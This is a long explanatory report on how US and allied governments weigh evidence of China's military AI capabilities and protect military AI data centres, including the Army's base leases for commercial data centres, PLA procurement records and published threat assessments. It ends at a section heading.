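# How governments assess Chinese AI and protect military AI data centres from espionage

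## What is being assessed and what a military AI data centre is

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies in the United States and allied countries assess how capable Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) is, especially in the hands of China's armed forces. They also assess which models, data and methods China could steal from the data centres that Western militaries increasingly rely on. The two assessments affect each other. If China is close behind, a single theft could close the gap. If it has already stolen a lot, its progress is weaker evidence of what its own laboratories can do. Most of what governments have published on either subject is American, and so are the data centres described below.

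### Basic terms

The AI models discussed here each consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that uses them. Developers produce the weights through training, in which they run enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time until its outputs improve. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. Running the finished model is called inference. A user sends a question, and the chips use the weights to compute an answer. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, but they still need chips.

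A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models private, while the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models. This difference matters for both assessment and espionage, because an American tester can download a Chinese open-weight model and examine it for as long as needed, and spies have no need to steal weights that are already public.

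The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian research and industry serve military needs. Western defence officials are interested in Chinese chatbots because of this policy.

### Three different things called "Chinese AI"

Assessments often conflate the quality of China's civilian models, the PLA's actual use of AI, and China's ability to spy. Each needs its own evidence, because a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

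The easiest mistake is to infer military use from progress in civilian models. In its 2025 report to Congress on China's military, the Pentagon wrote that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap with the leading American models during 2024, and that military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity to incorporate recent private sector AI breakthroughs into military systems" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs*). Turning that opportunity into working systems can take years. The Pentagon gave its general workforce a department-wide platform for commercial chatbots only in December 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, even though American companies led the field. A military can also use AI without having leading civilian models, since a drone can recognise a vehicle with a small model that would not place in a chatbot ranking.

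A language model's benchmark score is even further from measuring a country's ability to spy. Intelligence services recruited insiders and broke into networks long before they had good language models, and a country whose models lag has more reason to steal. Models have some bearing on spying, because they can help intruders write code, and Pentagon officials listed cyber operations among the military uses of language models.

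### Who owns the computers

In this report, a military AI data centre is any site that trains or runs AI for armed forces or intelligence agencies. The government may own it, or a company may run it under contract or build it on a military base.

Government-owned classified computing is the most closed of these, and the Pentagon wants far more of it. For the fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, it asked Congress for $29.5 billion for its AI Arsenal programme, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The money would replace "scattered clusters" of AI chips with a planned set of hardened data centres at several sites and fill them with a first fleet of supercomputers. Each building would be accredited as a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, the American standard for places where people handle the most restricted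 intelligence. The request was part of a budget that counted on some $350 billion of extra funding, which Congress had yet to approve.

Other military AI runs in commercial clouds, on machines owned by companies such as Google. The Pentagon assigns these clouds an "impact level" based on how much harm a leak would do. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information. Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy keeps from general release, such as personnel files or technical drawings. Level 5 covers the more sensitive part of that material as well as unclassified national security systems, and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret.

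GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, offers commercial AI models to millions of military and civilian staff. It launched with Google's Gemini for Government, and within weeks the Pentagon announced that it would add xAI's Grok models at Impact Level 5, with the first deployment planned for early 2026. An intruder into a Level 5 system should find no classified documents, but might find the daily questions of a very large number of officials, which together could reveal a good deal.

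### Commercial data centres on Army bases

The newest arrangement puts a company's data centre on military land. On 26 March 2026 the U.S. Army announced in *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) that it had conditionally chosen two developers. The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, beside El Paso in Texas. CyrusOne, a data centre operator jointly owned by funds of KKR and BlackRock, would build on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, a test range in Utah. The companies would finance, build, operate, maintain and eventually dismantle the sites, at no upfront cost to taxpayers. The Army would rent them the land through an "enhanced use lease", under a statute that lets the armed services rent out land they are not using but want to keep.

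The leases would run for 50 years, according to Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers* also reports this as the Army's intention in its February solicitation. The Army's return is mainly in kind, since it provides land and gets access to computing power, as Nieberg (2026) described in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*. It is less clear how much computing power the Army would get. At Fort Bliss, Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business and the military would have a more secure portion, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The Army's announcement does not give the size of that portion.

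Fort Bliss is due to begin operating in fiscal 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027, and Dugway in fiscal 2029. But by late April David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy undersecretary, was giving the end of 2027 for Fort Bliss. He said the site would start with about 100 megawatts of computing and need 3 gigawatts by 2029. El Paso Electric, the local utility, has about 2.9 gigawatts of generating capacity in total. Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* put each project at $2 billion. Meta is spending $10 billion on a 1-gigawatt site in the same city, so $2 billion can hardly pay for more than a first phase at Fort Bliss.

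Army officials present the location as a security measure. Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, told reporters that the military has to protect its servers and that bases are therefore a good place for them. Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, which gives his argument some support. A fence and a garrison help against saboteurs but do much less against an intruder on the network or a dishonest technician. A site on a base also may not share the base's controls.

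Under a parallel scheme, the Air Force has offered land at five bases for AI data centres. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says the centres would mainly serve commercial customers, with no requirement or guarantee that the Air Force would use them. The Air Force would take its rent in cash or in kind. Where feasible, it would "move the fence" so that builders and operators could come and go without passing through base security. Such a data centre would stand on military land but might never do any military work, in which case it would not be a military AI data centre. If the Air Force later became a customer, it would be buying space in a building that people without base clearance had built and run.

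### The dispute in Congress

Veronica Escobar, the Democrat who represents El Paso in the House, set out her objections in a letter to Army Secretary Dan Driscoll on 21 May. Much of the letter concerned power, air quality, the speed of the environmental review and water, which is already short in the city. On security, Escobar (2026) wrote that the site was against the base's boundary fence and next to homes, and that Army representatives had admitted they had not finished their anti-terrorism and force protection assessments. They had also told her that sites deeper inside the base would interfere with training. Escobar found this hard to believe of an installation larger than Rhode Island, and asked for a classified briefing on the threats.

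Three attempts to write such concerns into law followed in June. The broadest came from John Garamendi, a California Democrat, who drafted it for the annual defence policy bill. *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Garamendi, 2026) would have required the defence secretary to certify, before the Pentagon signed any data centre lease, what military use the site would have and that it posed no risk to national defence. The secretary would also have had to assess hardware and software from "foreign entities of concern" and set personnel security requirements for builders and operators. Picon and Davidson (2026) report in *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA* that the House Armed Services Committee rejected Democratic amendments on data centres when it approved the bill on 4 June, but they do not list the amendments individually.

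Escobar then drafted a narrower text for the same bill's next stage. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Escobar, 2026) would have held up any Army project that needs more than 2 gigawatts until the secretary certified a full assessment of terrorism, force protection and cyber risks. The Army would also have had to show that it rejected other sites out of military necessity and not for cost or convenience.

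Escobar had more success with the separate bill that funds the Pentagon. The House Appropriations Committee accepted her language directing the defence secretary to assess how data centre projects affect nearby communities, and to brief Congress before construction starts on site. *Congresswoman Escobar Speaks on Military Funding, Military Promotions, Readiness and More* explains that the assessment must cover physical security and "mission assurance", the military's term for keeping essential functions running. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) confirms that the committee added such scrutiny before it advanced the bill by 34 votes to 27. The language requires a study and a report but gives Congress no veto over a lease, and the security items it lists concern physical harm and disruption. Of the three texts, only Garamendi's dealt with the origin of the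 equipment and the vetting of the workforce, the two matters closest to espionage.

At the end of 2026 it was still slightly uncertain whether the Army had leased land at Fort Bliss to Carlyle for a data centre. The Army had called the deal "not yet final" in March, and officials said in April that they had no definitive agreement with Carlyle. In December, *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, an In These Times feature hostile to the project, described the land as leased to Carlyle. Its source was a Military.com reporter who counted two of the military's many proposed sites as real deals. A lease has therefore probably been signed, but the claim is second-hand, and the same article still describes the data centre as something the government plans to build.

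The Army has meanwhile expanded the programme. In November it invited proposals for nine more bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, with bids due by 18 January 2027. The new leases would last 25 years, and the Army will consider a power plant on its own, but any data centre must come with a power plant, according to Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. In return, the Army now wants a more resilient energy supply for the bases (Federal News Network, *Army offers its land to private companies for power plants, data centers*, 2026), and computing for soldiers is no longer a main part of the deal.

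### Training and inference at these sites

Neither the Army's lease announcement nor the AI Arsenal plan, as DefenseScoop described it, specifies how much computing is for training and how much is for inference. The publicly known military uses are mostly inference. GenAI.mil gives staff access to models that Google and xAI have already trained. Fortune (2026) reported that in the 2026 war with Iran, the American and Israeli militaries used AI platforms from the software company Palantir to combine data from many sources and supply targeting information quickly. This also involved running finished systems. The AI Arsenal's supercomputers could be used for either training or inference. A 3-gigawatt campus at Fort Bliss would have ample power to train frontier models, but Carlyle's customers, who may have no connection to the Army, would decide how most of it is used.

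A spy would find different things at a training site and an inference site. A training site holds the training data, the developers' code and methods, and copies of the weights saved during training. If a military trains a model further on its own secret files, stolen weights could also expose those files, since models can sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on. An inference site holds the finished weights, along with the questions officers ask, the documents they attach and the answers they get. From these, an adversary might learn what the military is watching or planning to strike. Inference also tends to put copies of the weights in more places. With a commercial model, the developer keeps the original weights at its own sites as well, and security at the military data centre does not protect those.

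## How intelligence agencies gather and weigh evidence on Chinese AI

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about American military data centres from press releases, budget requests and letters from members of Congress. China publishes much less about its own, so Western analysts combine evidence from tenders, research papers, satellite photographs, chip sales and secret sources.

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommends two intelligence tasks for American agencies but sets no deadline or budget for either. The first is to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security. The intelligence agencies would share this work with the Department of Energy, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body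 that tests AI models. The second task is for the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American spy agencies. They would keep updating a joint assessment of how widely the security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI tools.

Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, welcomed the collection task because DeepSeek had seemed to catch many policymakers off guard. Some open sources had pointed out the company's importance months before it became famous in the United States, so officials could have learned of it by reading them, without any spying.

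### Military tenders

The PLA does some of its procurement publicly. It posts requests for proposals, which describe what a unit wants and invite bids, and later posts award notices, which give the winner and usually the price. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have collected these documents for years. For *Harnessed Lightning*, published in October 2021, they found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies less than about ten years old.

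McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) later examined a much larger collection in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, covering 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They counted 1,560 winning organisations and looked closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned, and two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. State-owned enterprises and military-linked research institutes still held eleven of the top fifteen places.

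Military-civil fusion is meant to bring in new suppliers like these. But the finding relies on companies' own statements about who owns them. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect, informal or hidden ties to the state, so the list probably includes fewer independent companies than it appears to.

The 2,090 notices that give a price add up to only $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. This is unlikely to be all the PLA spends on AI. The expensive systems probably go through classified contracts that never appear on a public website, and McFaul and colleagues warn that their notices may not be representative of the rest.

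The evidence on trends is even less reliable. The researchers were missing some contracts from the first four months of 2023, so they compared May to December of each year. They report a 16 per cent rise in the number of notices, but their own counts, 1,039 and 1,249, give 20 per cent. A rise in notices also does not necessarily mean a rise in military AI, because purchasing offices may have published more of their contracts, or added AI to the description of software they would have bought anyway.

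Award notices name the supplier but often give few details about the product, so *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years, concentrating on those for command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to predict events from news and social media, or better ways of detecting American ships and submarines. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often three to six months, so the researchers infer that the PLA was experimenting and expected some of the experiments to fail.

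A request shows what a unit wanted and an award shows that somebody agreed to supply it, but neither shows that the product worked or that soldiers use it. Probasco and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They also decline to count requests by technique or task, because many are too vague to classify. Their work is hard to check because the original documents are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual documents that they considered sensitive. Other analysts can ask them for details but cannot look up the quoted passages themselves.

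### Papers, patents and sales material

CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI, published from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics. Many of these writers thought AI gave China a chance to catch up with or overtake the American military, but many worried that the PLA was still behind in developing and fielding it.

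Articles like these are good evidence of what specialists discuss and which problems they take seriously, but weaker evidence of who is ahead. An officer who writes that the PLA lags may be right, may be repeating an American estimate, or may want a bigger research budget. Nearly all of the articles also predate ChatGPT, so they are old by the standards of this technology.

A patent describes a specific method, often well enough for an engineer to judge whether it could work. But an applicant can patent something without building it, companies collect patents for prestige and subsidies, and China keeps its defence patents secret. The number of patents a company holds is therefore a poor measure of their quality. Xiamen Yuanting, which makes a military language model platform called Tianji, holds more than 200 AI patents and software copyrights, according to Strider and SCSP's *China's AI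 Infrastructure Surge* (2025). The company advertises more than 70 uses for Tianji, including ambushes and missile defence. Its reported client list, which includes 14 senior PLA and Central Military Commission organisations, is better evidence than the patents or the advertising because it shows that military bodies have dealt with the firm, though they may have bought something other than Tianji.

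### Counting data centres

Strider is a private intelligence firm that sells research of this kind, and SCSP, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is an American non-profit that campaigns for US competitiveness in AI. Their report is best known for its figures of more than 250 Chinese AI data centres and more than 750 exaflops of computing capacity (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), but neither figure describes what China had running at the time.

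The figure of 250 comes from an analyst at a Chinese government-affiliated institute, who counted centres finished or under construction by mid-2024. Strider searched Chinese-language public sources up to March 2025 and found 207, of which 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced or were unfinished.

The 750-exaflop total likewise combines about 350 at operating sites with about 395 at announced ones, and it counts sites being built in phases at their planned maximum. Strider expects many of the unfinished centres to take five to ten years to reach full capacity. The report gives the number of sites covered as 184 in one place and 170 in another, and its breakdown adds up to 168.

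A bigger problem is that the total mixes different kinds of calculation. Chips can work with 32-bit numbers or with less precise 16-bit ones, which are good enough for most AI and at least twice as fast to process. Data centre operators in China often announce a speed without saying which kind they mean, and Strider and SCSP could not convert the figures to a common standard. The effect can be large. An official Chinese institute put the country's total computing power, for AI and everything else, at 246 exaflops in June 2024. That year, the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated 725 exaflops for AI computing alone, measured in 16-bit calculations.

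Satellite photographs offer a check that does not depend on announcements. From above, an analyst can see the size of the halls, the cooling equipment and the electrical substation, and can follow construction month by month. Power is the most useful of these clues, because chips need a roughly predictable amount of it. The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts for computing, and each chip, with its share of the surrounding server and network equipment, needs 1.5 kilowatts:

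100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts per chip ≈ 67,000 chips

The answer changes a great deal with the type of chip and with how much of the building is in use.

| Power per chip | Chips if the site is full | Chips if it is half full |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilowatt | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 1.5 kilowatts | about 67,000 | about 33,000 |
| 2.5 kilowatts | 40,000 | 20,000 |

So the same building might hold 20,000 chips or 100,000. If the 100 megawatts supplies the whole site and cooling takes a quarter of it, the middle estimate for a full site falls from 67,000 chips to 50,000. Analysts also need to know the type of chip to estimate computing power, since one chip may be several times as fast as another. Heat from the cooling system can help show whether a hall is in use, but analysts cannot identify the chips from a photograph of the roof.

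By the same arithmetic, Strider's total of 750 exaflops would take 750,000 chips and about 1.1 gigawatts if each chip managed a thousandth of an exaflop, roughly what a good American AI chip of 2023 could do in 16-bit calculations. That is little more than a third of the power the Army expects its Fort Bliss site to need by 2029. Slower Chinese chips would need more electricity for the same work, but with modern chips the whole national programme, half of which is unbuilt, could fit into one very large American campus.

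Satellites miss some sites. Strider and SCSP describe an AI data centre 30 metres under the sea off Hainan, and they found two Chinese-owned centres abroad, one in Indonesia and one in the Philippines.

None of this shows who uses the computers, because an army's targeting model and a shop's chatbot draw power in much the same way. Strider and SCSP therefore looked at ownership. They identified 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers, added the parent companies to reach 856 organisations, and found that 88, about one in ten, had ties to the PLA, the defence industry or organisations under American restrictions. They counted ties broadly, including being a registered PLA supplier. A telecoms company can sell the army phone lines and also own a data centre that does no military work. Evidence about a particular site is more useful. The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, for example,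 openly promotes "smart military" services, such as drone development and data analysis for combat, though this doesn't show that the PLA bought any of them.

### Chip sales and smuggling

Analysts who cannot see inside a data centre can try to count the chips shipped to it. Manufacturers know how many chips they sell, and customs records and company accounts show where some of them go. However, the accounts may record only the country where the buyer is billed, and the chips can end up in another.

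Smuggling cases fill some of the gap. Citing the Financial Times, Peter Wildeford of IAPS wrote that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of AI chips, including Nvidia's newest models at the time, into China while the administration was drafting its Action Plan. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, $1 billion buys 25,000 chips, which would fill well under half of the illustrative 100-megawatt site. Such figures are a minimum because the most successful smuggling goes undetected. For the same reason, an increase in known cases could mean more smuggling or better policing.

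The quality of the evidence also varies. In early December 2026 an American lawmaker said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged in a closed-door meeting that some Nvidia chips were diverted to China. AFP asked Mao Ning, a Chinese government spokesperson, about this, and she said she was not familiar with the specifics, according to the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on December 3, 2026* (2026). The public therefore has a second-hand account of a private remark, which doesn't include the number of chips or the buyer. An intelligence agency would want shipping documents and serial numbers before concluding much from it. The Action Plan would have the agencies help the Commerce Department find out where and how smuggling happens, and it suggests exploring chips that can report their own location.

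Tenders can link chips to a military customer, which shipping records seldom do. An older CSET study found the PLA ordering AI chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan and South Korea. Probasco and colleagues report signs in later requests for proposals that the PLA wants advanced American-designed chips. In April 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee was about to discuss a package of export restrictions, two of those researchers used this evidence to argue for restrictions in McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. This advocacy doesn't make the documents less genuine, but it means that one small group both supplies much of the public evidence and recommends what to do about it.

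### Intercepted communications and human sources

Intercepted messages and human sources can answer questions that public documents don't. A message between two officers might show that a system failed its trials, or that a unit now depends on it. An engineer inside a Chinese laboratory might know how many chips a model really took to train and whether its developers copied an American one.

Intercepted communications and human sources can both mislead. An intercept is usually a fragment, and the people talking may be mistaken, boasting to a superior, or aware that somebody is listening. A human source may have only second-hand knowledge, exaggerate for money, or work for the other side. Agencies therefore record how a source came to know something and how reliable the source has been before. They rarely publish any of this, since a detail could identify the person or reveal which communications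 the agency can read. As a result, public assessments often leave out the strongest evidence for their conclusions.

### From evidence to judgement

American analysts learn one method for weighing such material called analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst writes down every plausible explanation, lists the evidence, and asks how well each item fits each explanation. Evidence that fits them all equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst looks above all for evidence against an explanation, because people tend to collect support for the one they already favour.

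Suppose analysts want to know whether PLA brigades routinely use a certain AI targeting tool or are only trying out prototypes. Before looking at new evidence, they put the chance of routine use at 30 per cent, or odds of 3 to 7. They then find tenders for such tools. An army would publish these whether it used the tool routinely or was only experimenting with it. If the tenders are 1.5 times as likely under routine use as under experimentation, the odds become 4.5 to 7, or 39 per cent. Next, they intercept an order assigning trained operators for the tool to every brigade. If that order is ten times as likely under routine use, the odds become 45 to 7, or 87 per cent.

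Suppose somebody suspects that the PLA planted the order for foreigners to find. The analysts might then treat it as only three times as likely to appear if use is routine than if it is not, which lowers the estimate to 66 per cent. In this example, the whole batch of tenders moves the estimate by nine points, while doubts about a single intercept move it by 21. Analysts seldom put numbers on each item, but they still have to decide how much weight to give it.

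Finished intelligence reports express probability in words such as "likely". People understand these words very differently, so Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American agencies' standard for analysis, ties each one to a range of probabilities. British intelligence analysts have a similar scale, with gaps between the ranges.

| American term | Probability | British term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
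| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | about 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certainly | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% or more |

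In the invented case, the American analysts would have written "unlikely" after reading the tenders, then "very likely" if they trusted the intercept, or "likely" if they doubted it. When analysts call something likely, and their estimates are sound, they should expect to be wrong between a fifth and nearly half of the time.

The scale applies only to government analysts. When McFaul and colleagues write that their data "almost certainly" understate what the PLA buys, they are using the phrase in its ordinary sense, not to indicate a 95 per cent probability.

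Analysts state the probability of an event separately from their confidence in that estimate, which they rate as high, moderate or low according to the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is even. An analyst who knows nothing about a Chinese laboratory might also give it an even chance of success, but with low confidence, and one good source could change that estimate completely. Under Directive 203, analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. News reports often combine the two anyway and present a judgement of "likely, with low confidence" as a finding.

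### The CIA's briefings for AI companies

These judgements used to go mainly to presidents, generals and Congress. On 8 December 2026 The Washington Post reported that the CIA now shares some of its top-secret intelligence and analysis on Chinese AI with leading American AI companies, to help them keep their lead. The newspaper called this "a significant shift in practice" (quoted in Political Wire, *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies*, 2026).

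The CIA is briefing American AI companies on China's AI work, according to one current and two former officials cited by the Post. One of them said that the agency had created a new unit for this. The officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as recipients, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on China's AI work* (2026), but the Post could not confirm which of them take part or how detailed the material is. The CIA declined to comment, and the companies either declined too or did not reply. The current official said that Congress knows about the programme. Stan's summary of the Post's account, in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (2026), says that the briefings cover China's AI strategy, where its developers are advancing or struggling, and which American technologies its spies are after.

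American policy has long forbidden spying for the benefit of particular companies. Barack Obama banned intelligence collection for that purpose in 2014, and Joe Biden repeated in a 2022 order on electronic surveillance that collecting foreign trade secrets to give American firms a commercial advantage was "not a legitimate objective". The CIA would not tell the Post how the briefings fit with that order, but it could argue that they have precedents. The agency has tracked other countries' technical progress for decades, and during the Cold War it passed stolen Soviet weapons plans to American defence contractors. American agencies also regularly warn companies about hackers, and a warning that Chinese spies want a certain chip design would be similar. But telling a laboratory which approach its Chinese competitor has tried and abandoned could save it months of work, and would be much harder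 to distinguish from a commercial favour.

The briefings also make the evidence harder to weigh, because American AI companies publish their own claims about Chinese rivals and those claims feed into government assessments. If a company repeats something it learned from the CIA, and an analyst later cites the company as support for the CIA's view, the analyst has counted one source twice. Agencies call this circular reporting, and outsiders will struggle to detect it when the original briefing is secret.

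Asked about the report the next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China was "gravely concerned" and accused the United States of seeking absolute advantage and a technological monopoly. According to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2026* (2026), she also said that American intelligence agencies had "mischaracterized competition as a security issue, and stolen trade secrets from other countries", but she gave no example of a stolen secret. The Post's account does not make clear whether the companies have received any trade secrets or only the CIA's conclusions about how Chinese laboratories are doing.

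## What published government assessments say about China's military AI

The fullest public account of China's armed forces is *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), which the Department of War (the Pentagon) sent to Congress in December 2025. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The report mostly describes 2024, and even its chart of purged officers stops in May 2025, so its information on Chinese AI is largely two years old.

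The newer documents are narrower in scope. American intelligence agencies devoted about a page of their March 2026 threat assessment to AI. In November, Britain's cyber security agency published its annual review, and two US House committees reported on the PLA's use of Chinese language models.

All these documents mix observed uses of AI, plans that Chinese officers have written about, and Western analysts' conclusions. Readers often have to work out which is which, because the public versions include little evidence. The AI passages in the Pentagon's report name almost no sources. A sentence about an exercise near Taiwan ends with "according to the same report", but the text before it mentions no report, probably because an editor removed the reference before publication.

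### What the PLA says it wants

The PLA's ambitions are the easiest part to document because its officers publish them. These officers expect the next revolution in warfare to come when armed forces become "intelligentized", meaning that they use AI, big data and advanced computing throughout the force. China's official goals for 2027 include faster progress towards this.

Multi-Domain Precision Warfare is the PLA's main concept for fighting the United States in this way. PLA writings began to describe it in 2021, and it sits between China's unpublished military strategy and its doctrine for joint operations. According to the Department of War, the PLA would link its sensors, communications and command posts in one network. AI would help sort the resulting mass of data and find weak points in the American "operational system". A weak point might be a communications link that many units depend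 on. A central command would then quickly combine forces from several services against that point.

The department describes all this as something the PLA would do, and other parts of its report suggest that the PLA is still some way from being able to do it. The department judged that in a missile and air campaign against Taiwan, the PLA would probably struggle to assess the damage from a first strike in time to recommend a second, because several organisations would have to coordinate closely. Multi-Domain Precision Warfare depends on this sort of rapid coordination. In 2024, the PLA was also still writing the theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare while experimenting with different AI systems.

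The PLA intends wargames to make up for some of its lack of combat experience. It wants staff officers to simulate several courses of action and show the commander the likely result of each. It is also developing professional "blue forces" that imitate the equipment, organisation and tactics of the American military. The department wrote that the PLA is "almost certainly" working to improve its wargaming with AI, but did not name any AI wargaming system or estimate how well one might perform.

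Military-civil fusion is supposed to supply much of the technology. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of the main body responsible for it in 2017. The department says it works in AI through conferences, research funding, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks. These give officers and civilian engineers many chances to meet, but the passage gives no example of a civilian model that reached a weapon or headquarters this way. China has also made the policy part of a broader programme called the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", so analysts who search Chinese documents only for "military-civil fusion" may miss some of the activity.

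### The American threat assessments of 2025 and 2026

In their annual joint threat assessment for 2026, the American intelligence agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030" (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). The 2025 edition said that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by the same date. The date comes from a 2017 Chinese government plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That goal implies overtaking the United States, but the plan is mostly about research and industry, so it is weak evidence of what the PLA will do.

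The two editions differ more on military use. In 2025 the agencies wrote that the PLA probably planned to use large language models for deception, fake news, false online identities and network attacks. In the 2026 pages on AI and on China, the agencies credited China with a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and growing foreign partnerships, and described it as adopting AI "at scale", but did not mention any use of AI by the PLA.

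The reason for this omission is unclear. The agencies may have changed their judgement, or they may have had less space, since the 2026 edition discusses AI mainly as a general technology. They may also have had diplomatic reasons. The 2026 assessment refers several times to an agreement that the American and Chinese presidents reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and the Pentagon's preface calls relations between the two countries stronger than they have been in many years. None of these explanations would mean that the PLA had dropped its plans.

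The 2026 edition also notes that AI has "already been employed in recent conflicts" to influence targeting and speed up decisions. It names no country, but the agencies are very unlikely to have meant the PLA, which has not fought a war in decades. The description fits the American and Israeli use of AI against Iran much better.

### What outsiders have observed

The most recent claims about actual use come from the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee. A short news summary, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), lists their findings. The PLA has taken an interest in using DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on cyber ranges, which are practice networks for hackers. Procurement records show that the PLA also wanted servers able to run these models for a command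 system. More ordinary uses include writing medical records and helping doctors make decisions. The PLA has also explored running several Chinese models on isolated internal networks to write software and power AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

The summary describes the military as "actively using" the models, but the records it cites show only a request for servers. Even so, the findings are more specific than anything in the Pentagon's report about language models. They also suggest how the PLA may be getting the technology. Many of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models are open-weight, so a military unit can run one on a closed network without asking the developer. PLA use of a DeepSeek model would not by itself show that DeepSeek is helping the PLA.

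According to the committees' evidence, people linked to a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit also visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, several times, most recently in August 2026. The public does not know what they discussed.

American models may also be contributing to China's military AI. Reuters reported in July that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence (Baptista 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). If so, the researchers found something in the American models that they could not get as easily from Chinese ones.

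The Pentagon's strongest observations are about hardware, and they are not very flattering to China. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, Chinese manufacturers displayed a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter meant to control accompanying drones. They also displayed drone launchers, and aircraft designed to release drone swarms. The Pentagon judged that the advertised AI features were either hopes for the future or "modest present-day AI capabilities for narrow applications". China also advertised uncrewed systems that supposedly used AI to navigate and coordinate with one another, but most still needed a person to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

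The weak displays at the air show are some evidence that China did not have many working autonomous systems in 2024, because manufacturers have good reason to show any they are allowed to sell. The evidence is imperfect, since exhibitors exaggerate and the PLA may keep its best equipment out of sight.

The department also wrote that AI and uncrewed systems increasingly appear in PLA exercises, but did not identify an exercise or describe what the AI did. It reported that China was fielding satellites that automatically detect and track objects. These satellites may be the report's closest example of military AI in regular service, although the department does not call the technology AI.

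Its clearest statement about the actual use of language models is that, by 2024, hackers affiliated with the Chinese state had used AI for network reconnaissance, for social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and to refine "operational commands". The list closely resembles one that Microsoft published in February 2024, when it and OpenAI described how a Chinese group had used OpenAI's models. If that was the source, the observation is sound, but it shows Chinese hackers using American AI and does not show that they worked for the PLA.

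The same caution applies to propaganda. The Pentagon says an online influence operation called Spamouflage has spread AI-generated material and promoted a fake video of the Philippine president taking drugs. It links the operation to China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

### From better models to a stronger military

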